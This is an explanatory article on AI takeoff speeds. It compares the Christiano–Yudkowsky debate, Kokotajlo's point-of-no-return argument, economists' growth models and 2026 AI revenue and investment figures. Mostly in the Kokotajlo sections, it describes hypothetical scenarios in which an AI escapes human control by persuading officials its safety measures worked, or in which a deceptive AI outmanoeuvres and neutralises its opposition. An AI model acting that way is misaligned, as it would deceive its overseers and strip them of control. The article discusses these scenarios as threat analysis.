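| AI is as widespread by 2035 as computers were in 1995 or 2005 | Conceivable |
| Spending on particular AGI projects passes $50 billion | Weak evidence for Christiano |
| Such spending reaches $10 trillion | Perhaps 20 times as likely on Christiano's view |
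| World output grows by 10% in a year, clearly because of AI | Hard to achieve, and favours Christiano |
| A company prepares a factory that can copy itself, including its mines, chips and solar panels | Clearly Christiano's world |

Yudkowsky's most definite economic claim was that AI would not earn or attract trillions of dollars before it became very powerful, but he soon qualified it. He could imagine a chatbot that persuaded hundreds of millions of people to hand over much of their income before regulators could stop it. AI might then earn trillions and attract trillions in investment, much as Bitcoin had grown very large by escaping regulation. He said that this wasn't his main expectation. The next day he went further and allowed that a trillion dollars might go into what looked like AI research, with most of it spent on work other than the odd prototype that became the fatal system.

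Trillions in AI revenue would seriously undermine his account of regulation but not the rest of his view. He could still expect AI to cross a threshold and end the world suddenly during a boom. An industry of a few hundred billion dollars would do little to distinguish his view from Christiano's, because Christiano thought AI could reach that level of revenue just by redirecting existing spending on technology research.

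Yudkowsky's model also allowed for 10% growth, because older and narrower kinds of AI might spread through enough industries before anyone found the route to AGI. He said such growth would still favour Christiano's view, partly because AGI would have taken so long to arrive.

After reading Yudkowsky's figure of $10 trillion, Christiano gave about the same estimate for total spending on the way to transformative AI, including chips, data centres and research. He added that fast takeoff becomes significantly more likely if the true total is much lower.

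### Why they could not settle a bet

The obvious bet was on whether world output would grow by 10% in a year before any catastrophe, but Yudkowsky had nothing to gain from accepting it, however confident he was. If the growth came first, Christiano would collect. Until either happened, the bet would stay open. As Christiano told Yudkowsky, "you don't get to win until doom", and by then nobody would be alive to pay him or credit his judgement.

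A deadline would not have helped Christiano and Yudkowsky find a bet about the near future, because both thought growth would probably be ordinary for the next few years. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's model predicted extraordinary events at the end and nothing unusual before then.

In the second conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for something else to bet on. Christiano offered to bet on almost any number Yudkowsky named, including the economic value of coding models after two, five or ten years, scores on AI tests, progress in robotics and the sizes of industries. Yudkowsky answered that both of them would start by extending existing trends, as any competent forecaster would. He expected some trends to break sharply upwards but could not say which, just as he could not have said in 2015 that Go would be one of them.

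Yudkowsky would have preferred a bet on a whole collection of trends, which he would win if enough of them broke. Christiano was willing in principle if they could agree on how to count the breaks, but they never did. They also had trouble agreeing on terms for a bet about Codex's income. Yudkowsky offered to bet against any specific path for it, while Christiano wanted to bet on whether it would be above or below a set figure. Yudkowsky also worried that competition could keep income low even if the product became very valuable to its users.

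Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet partly because Yudkowsky expected regulatory bureaucracy to prevent sudden leaps in revenue, so his view produced few distinctive economic predictions. Christiano called this the main thing he learned from their first conversation. He had assumed that if a system could end the world without warning, some other system should be able to go from nothing to $100 billion a year in revenue without warning, and they could have bet on that.

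He therefore objected to Yudkowsky's claim that events kept taking people like him by surprise. He argued that someone who makes no prediction in advance shouldn't take credit afterwards. This is a fair objection about the record of predictions, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky is wrong about what happens at the end.

The search did produce some signs that anyone can check before a catastrophe. Christiano said that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI seemed very capable but added little value, or if the AI industry as a whole grew slowly. He also named several things that he did not expect to happen before world output had doubled in four years, although they might happen near the start of that doubling:

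- prototype factories that build other factories in less than two years
- automated researchers that can carry out the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input
- an AI that passes a competently run Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person, without being economically valuable

The second is especially useful because it involves only cognitive work, so it does not depend on how fast anyone can build factories.

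In online comments after the transcripts appeared, Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a forecast they disagreed on. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that by the end of 2025 AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Christiano first put the chance at 4%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This supports Yudkowsky's view of how suddenly AI can improve at a difficult task, but it is weak evidence about output, since Christiano had said at the time that a gold medal could come well before any massive economic impact.

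### The point of no return

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo defined the point of no return as the day we lose most of our ability to reduce the risk from AI, though he expected the loss to be spread over a longer period. He thought this point was reasonably likely to come before world growth became noticeably faster than usual. He later clarified in a comment that he meant growth of about 9% a year or more.

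Kokotajlo's argument is mainly about timing. Some set of AI abilities will eventually speed up growth, after a delay while businesses put them to use, and some set will bring about the point of no return, also after a delay. The abilities may differ, and so may the delays. Anyone who expects faster growth and the point of no return to arrive together has to explain why both should match. Kokotajlo accepted that faster growth might well come first.

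He gave several reasons why it might not. New AI abilities tend to be very expensive at first. An AI that cost $1 million a day to run could not replace ordinary workers, but it might be worth the money to a political faction that used it secretly as a strategist. Transforming the economy also requires new products, factories and chip plants, while politics and war can move much faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

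An AI might not need to seize power. If it wanted to escape human control, it could start by persuading officials that the safety measures on it had worked and that the people asking for more were paranoid. Many respected people would already be saying so. A company or government that dismissed the danger could use a much less independent AI to win the same argument. In other scenarios, rival superpowers keep their best AI off the market, or AI propaganda damages public debate so badly that societies can no longer deal with the problem. He also pointed out that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, though none could speed up world growth.

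Kokotajlo reported a year later that he and Christiano had discussed the essay, and that Christiano still expected growth to speed up before very powerful AI arrived. Christiano thought companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so a new system could affect the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one replaced it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly businesses can adopt AI compared with how quickly laboratories can improve it.

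One objection Kokotajlo answered in the essay itself was that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to cause a disaster, so some economic acceleration should come first. He replied that speeding up growth might require automating about 30% of human tasks, and that an AI able to do that might already be able to do something irreversible.

By Davidson's arithmetic, automating 30% of tasks raises output by at least 43%, which would add about 9% a year to growth if spread over four years. So if businesses used AI for 30% of tasks within a few years, growth would already have passed Kokotajlo's own mark. Kokotajlo's scenario works only if the irreversible step comes after AI is able to do these tasks but before businesses widely use it for them.

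Another objection was that any measure would be imperfect, and output is at least concrete. Kokotajlo preferred a vague definition of the right thing to a precise definition of the wrong one. He accepted that the stock-market value of the leading AI companies would be a significantly better guide than output. Share prices can rise years before output does, because investors can respond to what they expect AI to do.

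### European conquest and the Industrial Revolution

Kokotajlo used the European empires as a historical precedent. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. On the graph he used, world output was still following roughly the same trend as in antiquity. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from around 1760, and growth became very fast only around 1850. He suggested that many of the conquered peoples had passed the point of no return before economic growth accelerated.

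Christiano had described slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that, if so, we should expect an equivalent of the conquests before growth changes much.

Christiano disputed the history in the comments. He thought European growth was already extraordinary by 1700, and he used population figures, which are easier to find than output figures. The population of what is now the United Kingdom grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Even the lower rate was very fast by earlier standards. At 0.14% a year a population doubles in 500 years, so it would grow about 4,000-fold in 6,000 years. The usual estimates for the 6,000 years before AD 1000 are closer to a 50-fold increase.

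Kokotajlo had relied on figures for world output, which had grown as fast as 0.14% a year in several earlier centuries. An observer using those figures would first have suspected a lasting change around 1700. He agreed that output in the most advanced countries was a better measure than world output, because growth would speed up there first. By the end of the exchange, Kokotajlo thought the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had believed.

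Christiano then translated the episode into modern terms. He would not be surprised if output in the United States doubled in 15 years and then again in seven, and a cautious observer could be sure that growth had changed only at the end of the seven years. This narrows the disagreement considerably, since both men could accept that decisive events might happen while economists were still arguing about whether growth had sped up.

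The analogy has other weaknesses, some of which Kokotajlo mentioned himself. Nothing in it corresponds closely to an AI that pursues the wrong goals. The conquests also took more than two centuries, and a growing economy at home helped pay for them.

### Takeoff without output

Kokotajlo proposed a different definition of slow takeoff, based on conditions in the period before the first possible point of no return. By his definition, takeoff is slower to the extent that smaller AI failures have given people a chance to learn, the important AI systems differ from one another, many people are worried about the danger, many projects share the lead, and the world has already become strange in other ways. He thought Christiano's benchmark was probably correlated with these conditions, but not very closely.

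He described two futures in which the definitions conflict. In the first, businesses need several years to install new technology. Profitable AI is everywhere, the public is alarmed and many companies compete, so takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's definition. But a deceptive AI outmanoeuvres its opponents before the new technology has raised output much. Growth then goes from 3% a year to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's benchmark.

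In the second future, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI with a leading technology company. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, so it can't replace many workers, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opposition. High costs, scarce computing power and legal restrictions then limit its economic effect. World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's benchmark, although humanity lost control before most of the growth began.

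The second future is more damaging to the benchmark because an economist could observe a textbook slow takeoff and wrongly conclude that there was still time, whereas in the first the benchmark at least classifies a dangerous situation as a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo's definition avoids this problem but is much harder to apply, since nobody can confidently identify the period before the point of no return until it is over, and perhaps not even then.

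### Fast takeoff from short timelines

In comments on the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Kokotajlo put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70% in the intuitive sense of the term and at about 85% when defined by output. He credited the higher figure to Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, who had listed the conditions that must all hold for a four-year doubling of output to come first. Developers must build AI that can double the economy but does not lead to superintelligence in under four years, businesses must use it on a large scale, and regulators must let them.

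A long list of conditions can make almost any outcome look unlikely. Five independent conditions with a 70% chance each would all hold only 17% of the time. The conditions here are not independent, however, because the prospect of enormous profits from AI would give businesses a reason to adopt it and governments a reason to relax their rules. The condition about time is harder to get around, because even strong incentives cannot fit a four-year doubling into three years.

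Kokotajlo came to rely on that point. After OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model in December 2024, he wrote that recent progress made a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition look more and more likely, because superintelligence looked closer and weaker systems would have too few years left to spread through the economy and double its output. He expected output to double in a year or less once superintelligence existed.

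He still held much the same view in 2026. According to the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he thinks superintelligence is probably only a few years away. He now recommends that the United States and China agree to slow down and check each other's compliance, and he thinks GDP might double every year even under such an agreement.

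## Economists' case that bottlenecks keep growth modest

Few economists expect anything like the annual doublings that Kokotajlo thinks possible. Most published estimates are that AI will add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. Some economists expect so small an effect because they think AI will take over only a small part of the economy's work in that time. Others think AI may eventually do almost all work, but that growth will pick up slowly because the remaining work will hold back the rest.

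In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) expects growth to pick up slowly, even though he thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, recounts that electricity, engines, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. In a podcast interview that McDowell (2026) wrote up for Stanford's business school, Jones offered the hypothesis that every major invention runs out of easy improvements, and that growth would have slowed if the next one hadn't come along. AI might then only keep growth at 2% for another fifty years.

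Jones's favourite example is computers. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as the machines people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one, and Jones calls slow human tasks like this "weak links". Yudkowsky made a similar point about long chains of production, though he drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from it.

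### How one slow task limits output

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a standard formula for how tasks combine into output:

Y = (Σ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i and αᵢ is its importance. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If a task becomes 1% cheaper relative to the others, firms increase their relative use of it by about σ%. When σ is below one, spending on the task therefore falls as it gets cheaper. Computing seems to fit this pattern. Its share of American business income fell from about 4.3% in the dot-com era to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously.

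Suppose a restaurant's output depends equally on cooking and serving, and σ is 0.5. The formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/cooking + 0.5/serving). If both start at 1, output is 1. If cooking becomes a million times faster and serving doesn't change, output rises to just under 2. Speeding up cooking even more can't raise output above 2.

The same logic applies to a whole sector. If tasks that used to take up a share s of all spending become free and unlimited, and nothing else changes, output multiplies by:

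(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. Making it free raises total output by 2% if σ is 0.5, but by only 0.9% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. They take cognitive work to be a third of GDP, and making all of it free raises output by a little under a fifth.

The table shows the growth AI adds if it makes another 5% of the original spending free every year, again with σ at 0.3.

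| Original spending already free | Growth next year if freed workers stay idle | Growth next year if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 4.6% | 16% |
| 75% | 10% | 38% |
| 85% | 19% | 78% |
| 90% | 35% | 169% |

If freed workers stay idle, growth reaches 19% a year, the average rate for a four-year doubling, only once AI has made 85% of the original spending free. Output almost exactly doubles over the four years in which the free share rises from 75% to 95%. Freeing the last 5% then removes every limit on output, so this hypothetical takeoff is a borderline case under Christiano's benchmark.

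Jones and Tonetti's calculations for software and cognitive work hold everything else fixed, which oddly leaves the people who used to do the free tasks idle. Davidson assumed they would move to the remaining tasks, which is the main reason his gains from automation were so much larger. Jones and Tonetti's full model also lets workers move. If everyone moved and was as productive as the people already doing the remaining work, free cognitive labour would raise output by 78%, and the four-year doubling would come as the free share rose from 48% to 68%. Those figures are too high, because workers would need training and tools for their new jobs, as an accountant would to rewire a house. But how easily people can change jobs seems to matter at least as much here as the choice of σ.

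The result also depends on the value chosen for σ. Jones and Tonetti take 0.3 from a review of many studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. They also cite newer studies that find 0.4 to 0.7, and they treat that range as an upper limit. With σ at 0.5, free cognitive work would raise output by 50% even if nobody changed jobs, and at 0.75 output would more than triple. In his article, Jones calculates that replacing half of all economic inputs would raise GDP by 19%, which implies an even lower σ of about 0.2.

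### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

To estimate how much of past growth came from automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. They call this measurement "heroic". By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

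Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Automation raises growth mainly by moving work from people to machines that keep getting better. If firms had stopped automating new tasks after 1950, TFP growth through 2023 would have been 87% lower. These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half as high as estimated, the minimum gap between machines' and people's annual rates of improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

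For the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks in both production and research, and the extra output pays for more research. They run two main versions:

- When automation continues at its historical pace, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060 people are 13% richer than they would be if growth had never sped up.
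- When machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

When the model predicts infinite income, it is no longer a usable forecast. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers have kept changing. In May 2026 Jones showed a faster version of the computer scenario, with growth reaching 13%. The opening rate of 4.2% is already twice the long-run American rate, so if the scenario were right, growth figures would show a break with the past from the start.

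Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number, Φ. Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above 1. Roughly:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people at their tasks + automation rate/(1−σ)) / current growth

For the historical version, this is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or just under 1. For the computer version, with an automation rate of about 4%, it is about 2. The historical version would reach 1 if the automation rate were 1.75% instead of 1.7%. ChatGPT estimated the rate, and a difference that small is well within any reasonable margin of error. We therefore can't tell from the model whether growth would eventually explode if automation continued at its historical pace. Either way, growth would rise very slowly for decades. Jones and Tonetti also tried versions in which people always keep 3% of tasks, and at the historical pace these look the same as full automation for the next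 75 years.

In the computer version, growth climbs steadily through 10% and 20%, so American output would double over four years before it doubled in one. If the rest of the world kept pace, Christiano would call that a slow takeoff. Jones also said in the interview that he saw no reason growth could not be significantly faster within 25 years, so he disagrees with Christiano mostly about timing.

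Jones agrees with Kokotajlo that bottlenecks delay the benefits of AI more than the harms. The benefits require strengthening nearly all the links in a chain, while somebody who wants to do harm only needs to break one. An AI that is superhuman at programming could help an attacker hack the financial system long before it did much for GDP.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a much lower figure by a simpler route in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His formula is:

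gain in TFP = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the inputs to Acemoglu's estimate. About 20% of American work tasks are exposed to AI, and firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, so AI affects 4.6% of all tasks. It cuts the labour cost of each by an average of 27%. Because labour is only part of a task's cost, this corresponds to a saving of about 15% in total costs, and Acemoglu estimates a gain of at most 0.71% over the ten years. He then lowers the estimate to less than 0.53%, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn and later gains will have to come from harder ones.

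Bottlenecks contribute very little to Acemoglu's low estimate. It is low because he expects AI to do few tasks and to save a moderate amount on each. The estimate could therefore be wrong if AI becomes cheaper and more capable, whereas Jones's argument allows for that. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same formula to their own reading of the evidence and got about 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's rate. The formula also leaves out new products and faster scientific research. It is best suited to estimating what today's AI would save on today's tasks, and Acemoglu's inputs date from 2023 and early 2024.

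### The productivity J-curve

AI's productivity gains might also lag behind firms' efforts to adopt it. Firms that adopt a major technology have to retrain staff, clean up their records and redesign how they work. That effort is an investment, but national accounts count most of it as an expense, so measured productivity can dip before it rises. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve.

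A hypothetical insurer has 100 employees who settle 100,000 claims a year. It assigns ten of them to prepare its files and procedures for AI, and the other 90 settle 90,000 claims. Measured labour productivity falls by 10%, which understates growth because the ten are building something valuable. When they finish, all 100 go back to claims and settle 120,000. Measured productivity then rises by a third, which overstates growth because the real improvement over the starting point is 20%.

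New technologies have taken decades to raise productivity before. Cunningham reports that electricity took about 30 years, and that Goldman Sachs dates the start of past productivity booms to about 20 years after the breakthrough, when half of businesses had adopted the technology. So a decade of weak growth would not prove that AI is unimportant.

But the J-curve can hide only a limited amount of growth. For it to hide one extra percentage point of growth every year, unmeasured investment would have to rise by a further 1% of GDP each year, and after a decade it would take up an additional tenth of the economy. The J-curve could plausibly hide a gain of a few tenths of a point for several years, but not a doubling of output in four years.

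### Models in which growth explodes

Models of explosive growth share much of their mathematics with Jones and Tonetti's model. In an ordinary economy, investors can build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine is less useful than the last. That limit disappears if machines can do every task.

In Jones and Tonetti's own settings, firms invest 20% of output, 5% of equipment wears out each year, and the equipment is worth 2.5 years of output. The stock of machines therefore grows by 0.2/2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If machines produced everything and became four times as productive, the same 20% would buy four times as many new machines, and the stock would grow by 27% a year. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review many such models and find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automating research.

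Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, asked in a 2023 review whether AI that could broadly replace human labour would make growth about ten times faster. After considering objections such as regulation and physical bottlenecks, they found growth that fast plausible but thought nobody should be highly confident of it.

Epoch AI later built GATE, a model that links spending on computing to the share of tasks AI can do, and that share to output. According to Cunningham's summary, world output grows by 30% a year by 2035 with the model's standard settings. Its makers say growth might exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, but they also give 12% growth with 40% automated, so the results depend heavily on the settings. GATE assumes that a single planner invests for the good of everyone, which no real investor does, and under that assumption the best level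 of AI investment is about $25 trillion in 2025 alone. Erdil himself said he did not expect growth in the United States to average 30% over the next ten years.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the bottleneck argument. Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model appeared earlier, is one of the four economists who wrote it. Their model divides research into sectors whose discoveries help one another, so that better software, for example, speeds up research on chips. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and in the model bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes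 infinite within six years.

In Jones and Tonetti's equations, automation adds about x/(1−σ) to growth as long as capital keeps up, where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With σ at 0.3, doubling output in four years requires an x of about 12%, seven times the historical rate. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* considers an x of 75%, which would follow from recent trends in the length of tasks AI can complete, but suggests that 9% may be more reasonable. Even 9% would produce growth of almost 15% a year. The post also notes that nothing like this has happened in the past 80 years of automation.

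Explosive growth may not require fast automation. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, describe an economy in which automation always slows in the long run, yet growth still explodes once capital can accumulate, while wages stagnate.

### Whether innovation can target the bottlenecks

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that Jones and Tonetti built slow growth into their model by treating all ideas alike. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task by the same proportion, so inventors cannot concentrate on the few bottleneck tasks, where an invention would earn the most. The model also has no separate loop in which AI research improves AI. Davidson and colleagues partly supply one by dividing research into sectors.

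Coey seems right about the incentives, since the reward for removing a bottleneck grows as others disappear. In the earlier table, freeing 5% of spending is worth about 2% of output at the beginning and 35% near the end. But a large reward does not guarantee an invention. The last tasks may be last because they are hardest for machines, and Jones told his interviewer that land and natural resources could be weak links too.

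Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes how long human bottlenecks will last. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that they think people will probably keep for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a building. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on. Human bottlenecks would then disappear together, and σ would stop mattering until something else, such as energy, ran short. The blogger predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. That prediction depends on robots improving as quickly as software has, and the post's evidence is mostly about cognitive tasks.

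### Published forecasts in comparable units

Cunningham's list mixes forecasts of TFP, labour productivity and total output. The table below converts them to extra growth in labour productivity, which equals extra growth in output if people work the same hours. A rise in TFP also encourages firms to invest, so the table multiplies TFP figures by 1.5, the ratio that Aghion and Bunel use. The OECD's TFP and labour productivity figures have about the same ratio. Besides the models already described, the list includes work by economists at the IMF, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. It also includes Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's model of full automation.

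| Forecast | Published figure | Extra growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, US | TFP up 0.71% in ten years | 0.1 |
| Penn Wharton, US | GDP up 1.5% by 2035 | 0.15 |
| IMF economists, Europe | Productivity up 1% in five years | 0.3 |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pace, US | Income 13% above trend in 2060 | 0.3 on average |
| ECB, euro area | TFP growth up 0.3 points | 0.45 |
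| OECD (2024), US | TFP growth up 0.25–0.6 points | 0.4–0.9 |
| Aghion and Bunel | TFP growth up 0.68 points | 1.0 |
| Goldman Sachs, US | Labour productivity growth up 1.5 points | 1.5 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer pace, US | Growth near 10% in 2040 | almost 8 by 2040 |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation in 20 years | Growth of 18% | about 16 |
| GATE, world | Growth of 30% by 2035 | about 27 |

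The three largest figures are rates that growth eventually reaches, while most of the others are averages over five or ten years. If Goldman Sachs's figure applied to the whole world, output would grow by about 4.5% a year and double in 16 years. Doubling in four years would take about 16 extra percentage points of growth, which occurs only in the models with nearly complete automation. Korinek and Suh also ran a version in which full automation takes five years, and output then doubles every four years.

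The low estimates are weaker evidence than they look because they are not independent. The IMF and ECB economists adapted Acemoglu's method to Europe, and Penn Wharton, like Acemoglu, assumed that firms can profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks. If that share is too low, all of these forecasts are too low.

The experts surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will improve. Faster AI progress may therefore do little to narrow the gap between their forecasts until its effects appear in economic output.

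## AI revenue, investment and prices compared with the predictions

Christiano expected AI to generate very large revenue and attract very large investment well before anyone built the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to keep both much smaller. By late 2026, the two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had combined revenue of $118 billion to $138 billion a year, depending on the accounting method. Four technology companies were spending about $730 billion a year on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. Investment, but not revenue, is therefore approaching the trillions of dollars the two men argued about in 2021.

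### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target.

Annualised revenue is an informal measure. A company that takes in $4.2 billion in one month can multiply by twelve and report about $50 billion. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. Landymore (2026) writes in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the figure combines income from active subscriptions with projected customer usage over a year. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) gives actual revenue of $10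 billion for the third quarter, or $40 billion a year. The $50 billion and $40 billion figures are compatible, because revenue grew by half between the second and third quarters and the rate at the end of September would have been above the quarter's average. If $50 billion is right, fourth-quarter revenue should be about $12.5 billion.

In September many outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. Axios explained the difference in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026). Its sources said the higher figure counted sales through partners in full. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use OpenAI's models and the cloud company keeps $30, OpenAI's revenue is $100 when the sale is counted in full and $70 when only OpenAI's share is counted. Anthropic counts such sales in full, so $70 billion is the fairer figure to compare with Anthropic's.

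Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is an annual rate of $68 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that revenue for all of 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, 12 times the 2024 figure.

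Anthropic's revenue has grown about twelvefold a year for two years, but its growth is slowing. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. The second-quarter rate would multiply revenue by 35 if it continued for a full year, and the third-quarter rate would multiply it by a little under 5.

Coding tools account for much of this growth, though neither company separates them cleanly in its figures. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that Claude Code, its coding assistant, had reached annualised revenue of $1 billion six months after its public release. Codex's income would have reached $160 million in 2026 on the path Christiano sketched, less than Anthropic earned from all its products on an average day in the third quarter.

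### Counting each dollar once

Nvidia earns far more revenue than the AI developers do. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue was $81.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2026, including $75.2 billion from data centres. At that rate, data-centre sales come to about $300 billion a year.

Adding this to the developers' revenue would count some of the same money more than once. If an insurer pays Anthropic $100, Anthropic might pay Amazon $60 of it for computing, and Amazon might spend $40 of that on Nvidia's chips. The three companies would report $200 of revenue, but only the insurer's $100 came from a customer using AI. Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). A resold model can therefore appear as revenue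 in both Anthropic's accounts and the reseller's.

Christiano claimed that AI would be very useful before it was extremely powerful, so the best test is how much final customers pay for it. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic underestimates that spending because it leaves out Google's own models, Chinese developers and many smaller companies. Nvidia's sales mostly measure investment, and adding them to its customers' capital expenditure would count them twice.

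The table uses figures of $32 trillion a year for US output and $125 trillion for world output at market exchange rates. Its rows overlap, so adding them up would count some amounts more than once.

| Measure | Yearly rate | Growth over a year | Share of US output | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revenue, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | almost 3 times (third quarter) | 0.16% | 0.04% |
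| Anthropic revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 12 times | 0.21% | 0.05% |
| Both developers | $118 billion | 5 to 6 times (third quarter) | 0.37% | 0.09% |
| Nvidia data-centre sales, quarter to April 2026 | $301 billion | 1.9 times | 0.94% | 0.24% |
| Capital expenditure of four technology companies, 2026 guidance | $730 billion | 1.8 times | 2.3% | 0.6% |

Counting OpenAI's partner sales in full raises the two developers' total to $138 billion, or 0.43% of US output. Many of their customers are abroad, so the shares give only a sense of scale and do not measure AI's share of the US economy.

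### Capital expenditure

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They had spent over $515 billion since January and expected to spend $720–740 billion for the year. Fitzgerald's figures imply about $250 billion for 2024, and the companies' quarterly reports add up to roughly $410 billion for 2025. Spending therefore multiplied by about 1.6 in 2025 and should multiply by about 1.8 in 2026.

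| Company | Guidance for 2026 in January | Guidance for 2026 in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The October guidance implies $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as the third. The lack of growth is partly due to supply constraints. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside companies delivered data-centre capacity late.

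By the end of October, the companies had given only early, qualitative guidance for 2027. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model in which AI-related capital expenditure grows 16% a year, from $765 billion in 2026 to about $1.6 trillion in 2031, which is far below the recent pace of growth.

These totals are an imperfect measure of AI investment. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn that the totals include spending unrelated to AI. The totals also leave out data centres that the companies lease, which are a growing part of AI investment. These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody outside the companies knows which is larger.

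### Prices of chips and computing

Prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the economist Dean Baker's *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (October 2026). That is about 3.1% in three months. Computer prices normally fall, partly because statisticians count a faster machine sold at the same price as a price cut, so even a modest rise is unusual.

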